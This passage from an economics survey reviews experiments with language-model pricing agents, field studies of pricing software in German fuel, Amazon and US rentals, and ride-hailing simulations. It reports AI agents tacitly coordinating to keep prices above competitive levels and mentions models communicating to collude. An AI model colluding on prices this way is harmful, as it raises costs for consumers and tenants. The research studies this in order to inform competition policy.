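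To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset each of the 42 runs to an early period, between the second and the thirteenth. They then replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and let it choose a price again. Across 3,024 such trials, prices were 0.039 higher than in the original runs. In another 4,032 trials, they inserted sentences about undercutting the rival instead, and prices were 0.038 lower. They erased the insights in both sets of trials, so the erasure alone cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

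The effect of the sentences also depended on which version the agents started with. Sentences about price wars raised prices by 0.058 under the second version but by only 0.020 under the first, which suggests that agents with the first version were already avoiding price cuts. Sentences about undercutting had the larger effect under the first version.

The experiment shows that concern about price wars is one cause of high prices, but probably not the only one. The increase of 0.039 is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and joint-profit prices, and changing a single note cannot show how the effect would build up over a whole run.

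The evidence that agents punish price cuts is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on both sellers' previous prices. On average, agents responded to a rival's price cut of 0.10 by cutting their own price by about 0.01 with the first version and by 0.002 with the second. Part of the response lasted into later periods, and Fish and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with reward and punishment. But a seller in this market that cared only about current profit would respond to the same cut by lowering its price by about 0.04. Unless a few reactions were much more severe than the average, the agents avoided price wars that their rivals were unlikely to start.

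### Patience and information

Theory predicts that collusion requires patience and the ability to detect price cuts. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested both predictions in the worked market. Their agents used a publicly downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The instructions gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted agents a discount factor of 0. Each agent saw up to 100 past periods and its own last plan. A run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. They ran each pairing 10 times.

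| Two sellers | Average price | Increase over the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, one cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |

One short-sighted seller removed more than half of the price increase. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller charged 1.65 and the short-sighted one charged 1.60. By the demand formula, the short-sighted seller earned about 0.30 per period and the patient one about 0.26, both more than under competition.

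Fish and colleagues had found that patience made no difference to prices. When they added a sentence to the second version of their instructions saying that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price stayed at 1.69. The instructions may explain the disagreement. A general preference for earlier profit is compatible with a discount factor of 0.95 or higher, whereas a discount factor of 0 rules out any concern for the future. In Fish and colleagues' runs, the added sentence even made the agents' plans 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars.

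Missing information makes collusion harder because undetected price cuts go unpunished. If a rival notices only half of all price cuts, Keppo and colleagues' formula raises the required discount factor in the worked market from 0.39 to 0.56. That is still far below 0.95, and the seller without price data could have noticed a cut from its falling sales. Theory alone therefore does not explain why prices fell so far. In the run described in detail, the less informed seller held its price at 1.60 while its rival tested higher prices and then undercut it at 1.55.

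A repeat with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per pairing, complicates the claim that such differences make collusion fragile. Two patient agents charged 2.31, far above the price that maximizes joint profit. The average price was 2.00 with one short-sighted seller and 2.09 with one less informed seller. Prices fell, as before, but toward the level that maximizes joint profit. If both sellers charged the average price, the collusion index would rise from 0.14 to 0.96 in the first case and to 0.83 in the second. Customers and sellers would both be better off than at 2.31.

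Two GPT-5-mini agents told to ignore the future charged 1.05, barely above cost. At that price, each earns only about a tenth of the competitive profit. A seller that cares only about today's profit should charge 1.473, so the instruction did not make these agents good short-term optimizers.

### What the model sees

*How language model agents reshape price competition* compared complete designs for a pricing agent. In one design, modelled on that of Fish and colleagues, the agent sets a price every period after reading the full history, including its rival's prices. In a cheaper design, the agent reads only a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 periods and assigns probabilities to 21 possible prices. Software then draws each period's price from these probabilities until the agent updates them.

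The two designs produced nearly opposite results when the goods were identical and the seller with the lowest price won every customer. Sellers with the full history left consumers only 15% of the available surplus, while sellers with the other, cheaper design left them 95%. The full-history agents kept prices high in a setting where undercutting is most tempting and most standard learning methods end up pricing close to cost.

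To find the cause, *How language model agents reshape price competition* changed one feature at a time in a market with logit demand, with five runs for each change. The results fit on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the joint-profit price:

- The original design scored close to 1. It still did when the agents had to choose from 21 prices or answer with probabilities.
- Shortening the history did not lower prices.
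- Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the history with a summary, roughly halved the score.
- Both changes together lowered it further, and the complete cheaper design scored 0.13.

Information about rivals therefore mattered more than the form of the answer, which supports Keppo and colleagues' result with DeepSeek-R1. But runs with restricted information varied widely, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

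Hiding a rival's prices from a pricing agent does not always protect customers. In a single run with identical goods, an agent with the full history competed against one that saw only summaries of its own results. The better-informed agent kept returning to a high price, and its rival learned from its own sales that it could charge almost as much. Prices cycled repeatedly at levels well above cost, and the less-informed agent earned 71% of the profit in the last 100 periods.

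The cheaper design also outperformed four standard learning algorithms, including PPO and Exp3, earning 71–72% of the combined profit over 2,000 periods. It undercut these rivals while they were still experimenting. This advantage gives a firm a reason to adopt a language model even in a market where prices stay low.

Keppo and colleagues likewise found low prices when one of their patient agents faced a Q-learning agent that had already trained against a copy of itself. After 1,000 periods, the lower of the two prices averaged 1.51 when the Q-learning agent had stopped learning and 1.58 when it kept learning. They conclude that the two kinds of algorithm cannot interpret each other's signals. A simpler explanation is that the partner was new. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents also lost most of their coordination when they met a Q-learning agent from a different pair.

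### Four models in one market

Competing shops may well rent pricing software built on different models, so Lee put four sellers in the logit market and varied which models ran them. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, each the cheapest its developer offered in September 2026, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. All received the same instructions, shortened from Fish and colleagues' first version.

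Lee tested eleven mixes of models, running each mix 20 times for 200 periods, which took 176,000 calls to the models. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the price that maximizes joint profit is 2.05. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods. Consumers' loss is given as a share of the surplus they would have at the competitive price. Under full collusion, it would be 65%.

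| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Consumers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 51% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 77% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 16% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 72% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 65% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 44% |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 55% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 20% |
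| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 10% |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 6% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 4% |

The collusion index alone would be a poor guide to these markets. Four GPT sellers have a negative index, yet they cost consumers more than a cartel would. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, where hardly anyone buys. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and in 4 of the runs with four Gemini sellers, prices stayed there. Each seller in those runs earned less than half of the competitive profit, but the sellers described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

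Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding Gemini to a market of DeepSeek sellers raised the index from 0.24 to 0.73, but markets that combined Claude with DeepSeek or GPT had an index below the average of their two models.

Lee attributes this to the first 30 periods. Gemini started high and stopped lowering its price early, while Claude started at 2.50 and followed its rivals further down. After that, both rarely changed their prices, so the market tended to stay at the level it had reached. GPT kept changing its prices, and only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers reached stable prices, compared with 102 of the 120 without them.

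Statistical support for individual mixes is limited. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the market with one seller of each model differed significantly from the average of its components, and only on one of Lee's two tests.

*Institutional AI* (2026) also finds little benefit from mixing models from different developers. The study used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash as sellers, in pairs that chose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee, pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs that shared a model.

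### Who profits when the models differ

The seller that keeps prices high usually earns less than the one that prices just below it. In Lee's markets with two models, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. When Gemini competed with DeepSeek, for example, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. The lower price gave each DeepSeek seller an extra profit equal to 28% of the gap between competitive and joint-profit earnings.

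The advantage lasted because the higher-priced sellers seldom responded. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut by a rival lowered their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time. A seller in a market at the joint-profit price could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50 while the others kept theirs unchanged. With so little retaliation, a credible threat probably wasn't keeping these prices high. It seems more likely that the agents had stopped looking for better prices, which Calvano and colleagues would call a failure to learn.

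Fish and colleagues found the same division of profit between two copies of GPT-4. When one seller had the first version of the instructions and its rival had the second, both prices stayed above the competitive level. The seller with the first version charged more and earned less than its rival.

A leader can avoid this outcome if it later undercuts its rival. Keppo and colleagues paired their usual model with one less than half its size. In the run they describe, the larger model held a steady price at first, and the smaller one gradually learned to follow. Once the smaller model had committed to a price of at least 1.80, the larger one moved to 1.75. The larger model then earned about 0.34 per period and its rival 0.30, according to the demand formula.

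### The number of sellers, on one scale

Most of these experiments use the same demand formula, so their prices can be placed on the scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the price that maximizes joint profit). Both benchmarks change with the number of sellers. In each market below, all sellers used the same language model.

| Study | Model | Sellers | Average price | Position on the scale |
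|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues, second version | GPT-4 | 2 | 1.69 | 0.48 |
| Fish and colleagues, first version | GPT-5.2 | 2 | 1.79 | 0.70 |
| Keppo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| Keppo and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 2 | 2.31 | 1.86 |
| Keppo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Keppo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 1.63 | 0.42 |
| Lee | DeepSeek Flash | 4 | 1.51 | 0.24 |
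| Lee | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1.91 | 0.80 |
| Lee | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4 | 2.29 | 1.33 |
| Lee | GPT-5 nano | 4 | 2.62 | 1.78 |
| Keppo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 1.51 | 0.26 |

In Keppo and colleagues' experiment with five sellers, the price was still about 15% above the competitive level. The lowest price in the final period averaged 1.51, while the competitive price for five sellers is about 1.31. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion disappears with five sellers because they measured every market against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, which makes the gap only 3%. The 15% estimate is conservative, since the sellers never reached similar prices and 1.51 reflects only the lowest.

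The same correction changes the result for three sellers. The price that maximizes their joint profit is 2.00, which is also the average price the agents charged, so adding the third seller did not weaken collusion. Collusion began to weaken only with a fourth seller, and the agents then took 542 periods to meet the stopping rule, up from about 200.

The choice of model can matter more than the number of sellers. Four Claude sellers ended up higher on the scale than two DeepSeek-R1 sellers. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, four agents with the full history settled at the highest allowed price, while three such agents kept undercutting each other and then raising their prices again. Each of these results came from a single run, so the difference may be due to chance.

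In separate studies with different instructions, the two smallest OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 nano, priced far above the level that maximizes joint profit. GPT-5.2 did not, on average. Better models might therefore avoid the most extreme prices, but that could also make them more effective at earning collusive profits.

### How far the results carry

The simulated shops are much simpler than real ones. Each sells one product at a constant cost, never runs out of stock, and faces at most four rivals. Demand follows a smooth formula that, in most runs, never changes. A real shop sets thousands of prices at once and has to separate the effect of a price change from the effect of the weather or a holiday.

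The market is also well known among economists, so a model may have read about it in training. Keppo and colleagues tested their model's basic pricing skill with unfamiliar numbers, and it came within 5% of the correct price in at least 42 of 50 attempts. But the main experiments used the standard values.

Researchers wrote all the instructions, and changing a few words could move prices as much as the differences they set out to study. Nobody knows what instructions firms typically write. A firm might add a target for sales volume, have an employee approve each price, or give its software access to email. Fish and colleagues point to an Andon Labs experiment in which language models communicated to collude.

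Lee does not expect the ranking of the four models to last. Two batches of runs on consecutive days in September 2026 sometimes gave different results. For two Gemini and two GPT sellers, the average collusion index was 0.05 on the first day and 0.65 on the second. Each batch had only 10 runs, so the difference may be chance, but Lee could not rule out that a developer had changed its model overnight.

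## Field studies of pricing algorithms in fuel, online retail and rental housing

Researchers studying a real market often have little more than the prices, whereas in a simulation they choose the pricing agents and know the costs, the demand formula and the competitive price. *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022) points out that information about firms' pricing technology is rarely available. Economists may therefore have to work out which firms use software before they can measure its effect. Firms also choose whether to adopt it, and a good manager might both buy the software and earn higher profits, so a simple comparison of users with non-users proves little. Even where software raises prices, it may do so by forecasting demand better, by following a crude rule, or by drawing on data that one supplier collects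 from several competitors.

The main field studies differ in how much of the software researchers could observe. For German petrol stations, they inferred from prices alone that a station had begun using pricing software. On Amazon, they could see which simple rules sellers had chosen. For apartments in the United States, they knew whose software a landlord used but not how it calculated rents.

### Petrol stations in Germany

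Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the first empirical study of how the spread of pricing software through an industry affects competition. According to trade publications, software that learns from past prices and sales became widely available to German stations in 2017.

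The records did not show which stations used pricing algorithms, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in four behaviours: how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly its price reacted to crude oil shocks and to local weather. For each behaviour, they found the week with the sharpest change. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, report in a summary of the study that about 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

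A new manager or company policy could produce the same changes, so some of these stations may not have installed any software, though the timing suggests that many did.

Because stations choose whether to adopt, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for a decision at the brand's headquarters. A brand might subsidize the software or train staff to use it, and would be unlikely to do so because of conditions at one station. They then measured how margins changed at stations that were likelier to adopt for this reason. This method works only if headquarters did not introduce some other profitable policy at the same time. In the study's 2021 version, Assad and colleagues also used the quality of local broadband, which the software needs, and found similar but somewhat larger effects.

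The comparison of markets with and without rivals was meant to separate weaker competition from better management. Software that merely tracked costs or predicted demand should help a station that has no rival nearby as much as one that does. If margins rise only where stations compete, the software has probably changed how they compete. The 2021 version, which used three signs of adoption and classified about 30% of stations as adopters, gives these results:

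| Local market | Who adopted | Change in margin per litre |
|---|---|---|
| No rival in the postcode | The only station | No significant change |
| At least one rival | The station studied | +0.9 cents |
| Two stations | One of them | No change |
| Two stations | Both | +3.2 cents, or 38% |

An early version of the paper, which Assad released in 2020, put the increase in margins for pairs of stations at 28%. The estimate changed in the version the journal accepted, where margins were almost 40% higher in markets of two or three stations that had all adopted algorithmic pricing than in those where none had. The average effect of adoption across all markets was about 15%. These increases are similar in size to those economists have measured when petrol stations coordinated their prices in other ways.

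The price increases were modest for drivers. In markets with two stations, prices rose by about 4 cents per litre when both adopted pricing algorithms, which adds about 2 euros to the price of a 50-litre tank. The average increase after adoption was 0.6 cents per litre, or 30 cents a tank. At stations without a rival, the highest prices fell slightly.

Margins rose only where both stations adopted pricing algorithms, which matches the results from Werner's laboratory markets with two sellers. This finding fits less well with Brown and MacKay's theory of unequal pricing speed, in which one fast seller is enough to raise prices.

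### Why margins took a year to rise

In the 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. If the software had raised margins simply by reacting faster or matching every price cut, they should have risen within weeks. Assad and colleagues concluded that the programs gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

Other explanations remain possible. Managers may have overruled the software at first, or its developers may have changed it in 2018. The developers say that a large majority of users let it run without human intervention, which counts against the first explanation, but nobody has independently checked this for the stations in the study. The data also cover only roughly half a year of higher margins, since most adoption took place in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018.

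A station that changes its price ten times a day makes 3,650 changes in a year, far too few to learn by trial and error as slowly as Calvano and colleagues' agents did. Developers first train their software on past prices and sales, but records from before 2017 would contain little about how another program responds to a price cut.

The stations' pricing behaviour gives the collusion explanation some further support. After both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to respond to the other's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow an increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. These changes happened at about the same time as margins rose, and they are what one would expect if price cuts had become unprofitable. However, a simple price-matching rule would also produce immediate cuts,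 and Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in Germany in 2015.

The study also does not establish whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted the software of one company, a2i Systems. A program that received data from two competitors could coordinate their prices directly, without either station's software having to learn about the other. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software in use, because the remedy for a shared program would differ from the remedy for programs that learn independently. They stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand in the study.

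### Sellers on Amazon

Many small online sellers use *repricers*, programs that change prices according to a rule the seller picks from a menu. Amazon puts all offers for the same product on one page and features one of them in the "Buy Box", where most customers click. The featured offer is usually the cheapest or close to it. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff studied sellers who used one repricing company, with data on when each seller switched the program on. A seller can lose more than half of its Buy Box sales if a rival cuts its price by 1%.

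Repricers lowered prices at first. Sellers who started to use one cut their prices by about 17%, and the market price of the product fell by nearly 10%. In Musolff's day-by-day estimates for 27,314 offers, the seller's price was about 7% lower on the first day and 14% lower after a month. The share of time that the seller's offer was in the Buy Box rose by about ten percentage points, from 26%. Prices had been steady in the two weeks before the change, so sellers probably did not switch the program on in response to a price war that had already begun.

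Most of these programs undercut the cheapest rival, down to a minimum set by the seller. When two sellers use such a rule, they push each other's prices down toward those minimums. Repricing companies therefore developed *resetting* rules, which undercut in the same way but regularly raise the price back to a high level. A rival whose program undercuts the lowest price on the page then raises its own price to just below the new one. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, adopting a resetting rule eventually raised both competitors' prices and the market price by 11.4%.

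No learning agent is involved, since people wrote both rules, and neither program punishes anyone. In Musolff's model, the result depends on which rules meet:

- If both sellers undercut, the price falls to cost.
- If both reset, it also falls to cost.
- If one undercuts and the other resets, the price slides down from well above the monopoly price to about equally far below it, jumps back up, and averages the monopoly price.

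The last case resembles the Edgeworth cycles in Klein's simulations, except that here each seller's rule is the best response to the other's. If sellers meet in random pairs, at most half of the pairs can have one seller using each rule. In this model, the average price across all products can therefore rise at most halfway from cost to the monopoly price. The cycle is fragile with more sellers, because two programs that both undercut the cheapest offer will keep undercutting each other even when a third seller tries to raise the price.

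The model predicts that resetting could spread and raise prices significantly, but it was still rare in Musolff's data. At least one offer on a product was cycling only about 2% of the time, even though the sample favoured products with at least one repricer. This figure misses some real cases because it uses a strict definition of cycling, which requires at least seven price cuts in a row and at least four cycles in succession.

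The effect of repricers on profits is unclear. Musolff had sales and cost data for only 4,035 offers, and the sellers were probably unusual because they had chosen to report their costs. For these offers, the fall in prices was small and not statistically significant, and sales and profits seemed to decline after the switch.

The fastest retailers in Brown and MacKay's study of allergy drugs also seemed to follow fixed rules, but the researchers saw only the prices.

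Pricing software may also reduce what sellers spend on advertising. Amazon sellers bid for prominent places in search results, and this cost affects their prices. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, argue that algorithms can coordinate on low bids as well as on high prices, and that customers benefit if the saving on advertising is large enough. They collected data from nearly 2,400 product searches, repeated over time, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*. Prices were lower in categories where algorithmic pricing was common and shoppers considered few options before buying.

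Sellers can normally charge more when shoppers compare few products, so the finding is the opposite of what one would expect if algorithms colluded only on prices. However, it comes from comparing product categories, and those in which sellers use algorithms may differ in other ways. If the explanation is right, Amazon bears the loss from collusion on advertising bids because it earns less from its advertising space.

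### Rental software and the two reasons for high rents

Large US landlords have used pricing software for apartments since about 2005. It recommends a rent for each apartment, and managers reportedly accept 80–90% of the recommendations. RealPage's YieldStar and the Rainmaker Group's Lease Rent Options (LRO) dominated the market until 2017. RealPage bought LRO in December 2017 but continued to run it separately. RealPage has since settled a US government antitrust case over its software.

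Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, searched conference surveys, press releases and social media for the names of management companies that had bought pricing software, so they did not have to infer adoption from rents. They recorded when each company bought the software and from whom, and combined this with yearly rents and occupancy (the share of apartments that are let) for 2005 to 2019. By 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments in 50 metropolitan areas. Managers used pricing software for about 25% of the buildings and 34% of the apartments.

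A single supplier of pricing software can connect thousands of landlords who each own a small share of the rental housing in a market. Economists measure concentration with an index that sums the squares of all market shares in percent, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The US Department of Justice considers a market highly concentrated above 1,800. In Seattle, the index was 61 for owners and 2,796 for pricing software.

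Software might raise rents because it reacts to demand faster than people do, or because it sets rents as though all its users were one landlord. Calder-Wang and Kim worked out what each explanation would predict:

| | Faster response, in a recession | Faster response, in a boom | Coordination, at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' rents compared with non-users' | Lower | Higher | The same or higher |
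| Users' occupancy compared with non-users' | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Users' rents as more neighbours use the software | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| Users' occupancy as more neighbours use the software | Falls | Rises | Falls |

The recession of 2008–2010 provides a test of whether pricing software responds faster to changes in demand, because only a faster response would lead users to charge less than non-users. In 2009, buildings with the software charged nearly 4% less than similar buildings without it in the same city, so the software did respond to demand. The evidence that it also raised occupancy that year is weaker, since only one of three statistical methods found a significant increase. By 2015, buildings with the software charged about 3% more and had lower occupancy.

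High rents in a boom fit both explanations, so Calder-Wang and Kim also compared neighbourhoods within the same city. Where the share of apartments using YieldStar was ten percentage points higher, YieldStar users charged about 0.4% more and their occupancy was 0.4 percentage points lower. For LRO, rents were 0.7% higher and occupancy was 0.6 points lower. A faster response or unusually strong local demand would have moved rents and occupancy in the same direction. But a rise in local costs could also have raised rents and reduced occupancy, so the comparison could not show which explanation was correct.

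### Working backwards from rents to costs

To rule out costs as the explanation, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how tenants in ten cities choose between apartments. A building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses about 3.3% of its tenants, but if all the buildings in the data do so together, they lose only about 1.3%. A landlord who took all the buildings into account would therefore charge a higher markup.

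They could use these figures to work out what each apartment cost its landlord, assuming either that users of the same software maximize their joint profit or that each user maximizes its own. If the assumption is right, the estimated costs should not depend on things unrelated to cost, such as how many similar buildings stand nearby. An error in the assumption leads to an error in the markup, which makes apartments with few close competitors seem to have oddly high or low costs.

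For 2009–2017, joint profit maximization fitted significantly better than competition among YieldStar users and, separately, among LRO users, with test statistics between 2.2 and 2.9 (the usual threshold is 1.96). There was no significant sign of coordination between users of the two programs. For 2018–2019, after RealPage had bought LRO, full coordination among all RealPage customers did not fit significantly better than competition.

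This pattern is evidence that a shared supplier played a role. If independent programs had learned to collude through their prices, one would also expect coordination between YieldStar and LRO, because their users competed in the same neighbourhoods. However, the test was probably less able to detect coordination between programs than within one, so the lack of a significant result does not rule it out.

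Calder-Wang and Kim say they cannot tell how the coordination arose. RealPage's software might have maximized joint profit by design, treated each landlord as a monopolist, or underestimated how strongly tenants respond to rents. Price tests that run in many buildings at once could have the same effect, as in Hansen and colleagues' simulations. Calder-Wang and Kim also discuss Harrington's argument that a supplier should want to recommend competitive prices, since landlords would hesitate to buy a program that overprices their apartments. But a supplier with many customers can impress them with the profits that coordination brings.

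### What tenants paid

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $25 to the monthly rent of an apartment with pricing software in 2019, or about 1.4% of the average rent. That is $1.26 billion a year for the 4.2 million apartments that used RealPage's programs. The paper gives a total of about $1.5 billion, which does not match its monthly figure. In slides for a conference at the Federal Trade Commission, they give a monthly cost of $53, but that figure assumes that RealPage fully coordinated the users of both its programs, which their test did not establish.

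The estimate leaves out landlords without the software, who can also charge more when their competitors do. It also leaves out the effect of the software's faster response to demand, which lowered the rents its users charged in the recession and raised them in the boom. The software therefore cost tenants more than the estimated $25 in 2019.

*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), likewise isolates the effect of coordination. Its appendix uses figures from a 2024 draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, in which a building lost 4.8% of its tenants if it alone raised rent by 1%, and 1.9% if all buildings did. The CEA assumed that this loss falls in a straight line from 4.8% to 1.9% as the share of apartments using pricing software grows.

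This shortcut can produce much larger effects. With a software share of 30%, it puts the loss at 3.9%, and the textbook markup formula then gives rents about 6% above the competitive level. With the figures from the 2026 version, the increase would be 11%, compared with 1.4% in Calder-Wang and Kim's full model. The gap arises largely because 79% of tenants who leave a building in the data move to housing the data doesn't cover, such as smaller buildings. Coordinating landlords therefore win back few of the tenants they drive away, and the straight line overstates their gain from acting together.

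Full buildings may further reduce the gain from coordination. In July 2026 the trade publication PYMNTS described an argument by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol that fixed capacity explains why Calder-Wang and Kim found such a small effect. When one landlord raises the rent, a nearly full building has little room for the tenants who leave. The two buildings therefore hardly compete, and coordinating their rents adds little profit.

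Landlords who share data may also raise rents without colluding. If a program gives each landlord more information about local demand, the rents that maximize each landlord's own profit will change. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for separating this effect from collusion without knowing what information the landlords had. The researchers work out the range of costs that could explain the observed rents if landlords had more or less information but did not collude. Rents that would require costs outside this range point to collusion sustained by the threat of punishment. The method needs no access to RealPage's code, but it relies on the demand estimates in Calder-Wang and Kim's 2024 draft, which they have since revised considerably.

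## Simulations of learning agents in ride-hailing and robotaxi markets

A ride-hailing platform that wants more customers also needs more drivers, and a robotaxi operator can serve only as many riders as it has free cars. Simulated sellers in earlier experiments faced neither limit. When researchers add these limits to a market with two learning sellers, the outcomes range from companies making almost no profit to drivers earning the lowest pay the simulation allows. The outcome depends heavily on how quickly drivers, riders and cars respond when one company changes its prices.

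### Platforms that set fares and drivers' pay

In *Algorithmic collusion in a two-sided market*, Koirala and Laine (2024) give two platforms identical PPO agents. Each agent sets a fare per mile and a rate of pay per mile for trips in both directions between two places. Drivers then split between the platforms, and riders choose a platform or public transport based on the fare and the wait. Each agent's input includes where the riders and drivers are and which service they use, but not the rival's fares or pay.

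The market starts with 5,000 riders and 1,500 drivers. Fuel costs drivers 5 per mile, and public transport costs riders 10 per mile. Koirala and Laine restricted fares and pay to between 5 and 20 and trained the agents for 500 episodes of 2,048 steps.

Two simulated markets differ only in how quickly drivers can switch platforms. In every step, the drivers consider ten random changes to their split between the platforms and adopt the one that earns them the most in total. A change can move all the drivers in a place to the other platform at once in the fast market, but at most 5% of them in the slow market.

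In the fast market, pay rose toward the fare and the platforms' profits shrank. In the slow market, pay fell toward 5, the cost of fuel, and the platforms earned steady profits. Koirala and Laine interpret the low pay as collusion against drivers.

This interpretation follows their earlier theoretical paper, *Decreasing Wages in Gig Economy*. In that model, if both platforms pay drivers only the cost of fuel, every driver would prefer a platform that offered slightly more. Low pay can therefore last only if the platforms don't outbid each other, which the paper calls *single-sided collusion* because they remain free to compete on fares. If they do outbid each other, pay rises until it equals the fare and neither makes a profit.

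That argument assumes drivers move at once. Suppose each platform has half the drivers, charges riders 10 per mile and pays drivers 5 per mile. Riders far outnumber drivers, so a platform's trips rise in proportion to its share of drivers. If one platform raises pay to 6, its margin falls from 5 to 4. In the fast market, it could attract nearly all the drivers in the next step, and its profit would rise by up to 60%. In the slow market, it would have at most 55% of the drivers after one step, and its profit would fall by at least 12%. Its profit would not exceed the old level until the third step.

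An agent that gave little weight to those later steps would keep pay low even without the threat of retaliation. A patient agent would keep pay low only if it expected its rival to match a raise, so tacit collusion is also possible. Koirala and Laine did not force one platform to raise pay to see how the other responded and whether the raise lost money. They also did not calculate what competing platforms would pay slow-moving drivers, so there is no benchmark for judging whether the profits are supracompetitive.

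Bargaining power alone may explain the result. An employer can underpay workers who hardly react to pay, whether or not a rival cooperates. The drivers in this simulation have especially little bargaining power because they cannot quit, even when their pay covers only fuel. The simulation also does not allow pay below the cost of fuel, so it could not show whether the agents would have paid less.

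*Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (Ghasemi, de Ruijter and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in Amsterdam where 200 drivers decide each day whether to work for one of two platforms or take another job at €12 an hour. The 2,000 travellers choose between the platforms and public transport, based partly on their own experience and word of mouth. The platforms adjust their fares in response to competition every 50 days, but they do not use reinforcement learning. Each keeps 20% of the fare, so it cannot pay drivers less for a trip without lowering the fare.

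Fares settled at €1.40 per kilometre, and drivers earned about €12.50 an hour, slightly more than in the other job. Ghasemi and colleagues then required platforms to top up drivers' earnings to a guaranteed minimum. With a guarantee of €9.60 or €12 an hour, fares fell to €1.20, because lower fares attracted fewer drivers and so reduced the number whose earnings platforms might have to top up. With a guarantee of €14.40, fares rose to €1.60 to recover some of the cost. When platforms could lock drivers out on some days, fares also reached €1.60 under the €12 guarantee.

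A wage rule moved fares by 14% in either direction while the same two platforms kept competing. A fare increase of that size is therefore weak evidence of collusion unless the researcher also knows how drivers' pay and other options changed.

### Network effects and the outside option

A platform is usually more attractive to riders when it has more drivers, and to drivers when it has more riders. Economists call this a *network effect*. In *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024) studied how network effects change what Q-learning platforms learn.

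Two platforms in their model charge two groups, buyers and sellers, who could stand for riders and drivers. A buyer's benefit from joining a platform, apart from personal taste, is

$$u_b=\phi_{bb}\,x_b+\phi_{bs}\,x_s-p_b$$

Here $x_b$ and $x_s$ are the shares of all buyers and all sellers who use the platform, and $p_b$ is the price for buyers. The number $\phi_{bb}$ measures how much buyers gain from the presence of other buyers, and $\phi_{bs}$ measures how much they gain from the presence of sellers. Either can be negative. The formula for sellers has the same form. Users choose one platform or neither, according to logit demand, and choosing neither is worth −2 in the main setting. The platforms have no costs.

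Each agent saw all four prices from the previous period. Training lasted 500 million periods, or more than 4,700 years if each period were five minutes long. The discount factor was 0.05, so the agents gave almost no weight to future profit.

Chica and colleagues ran 2,500 simulations with randomly drawn network effects and found an average collusion index of about 0.3, roughly the same as without network effects. They put Calvano and colleagues' index at about 0.2 for the same discount factor, and suggest that agents that each set two prices can communicate more through them.

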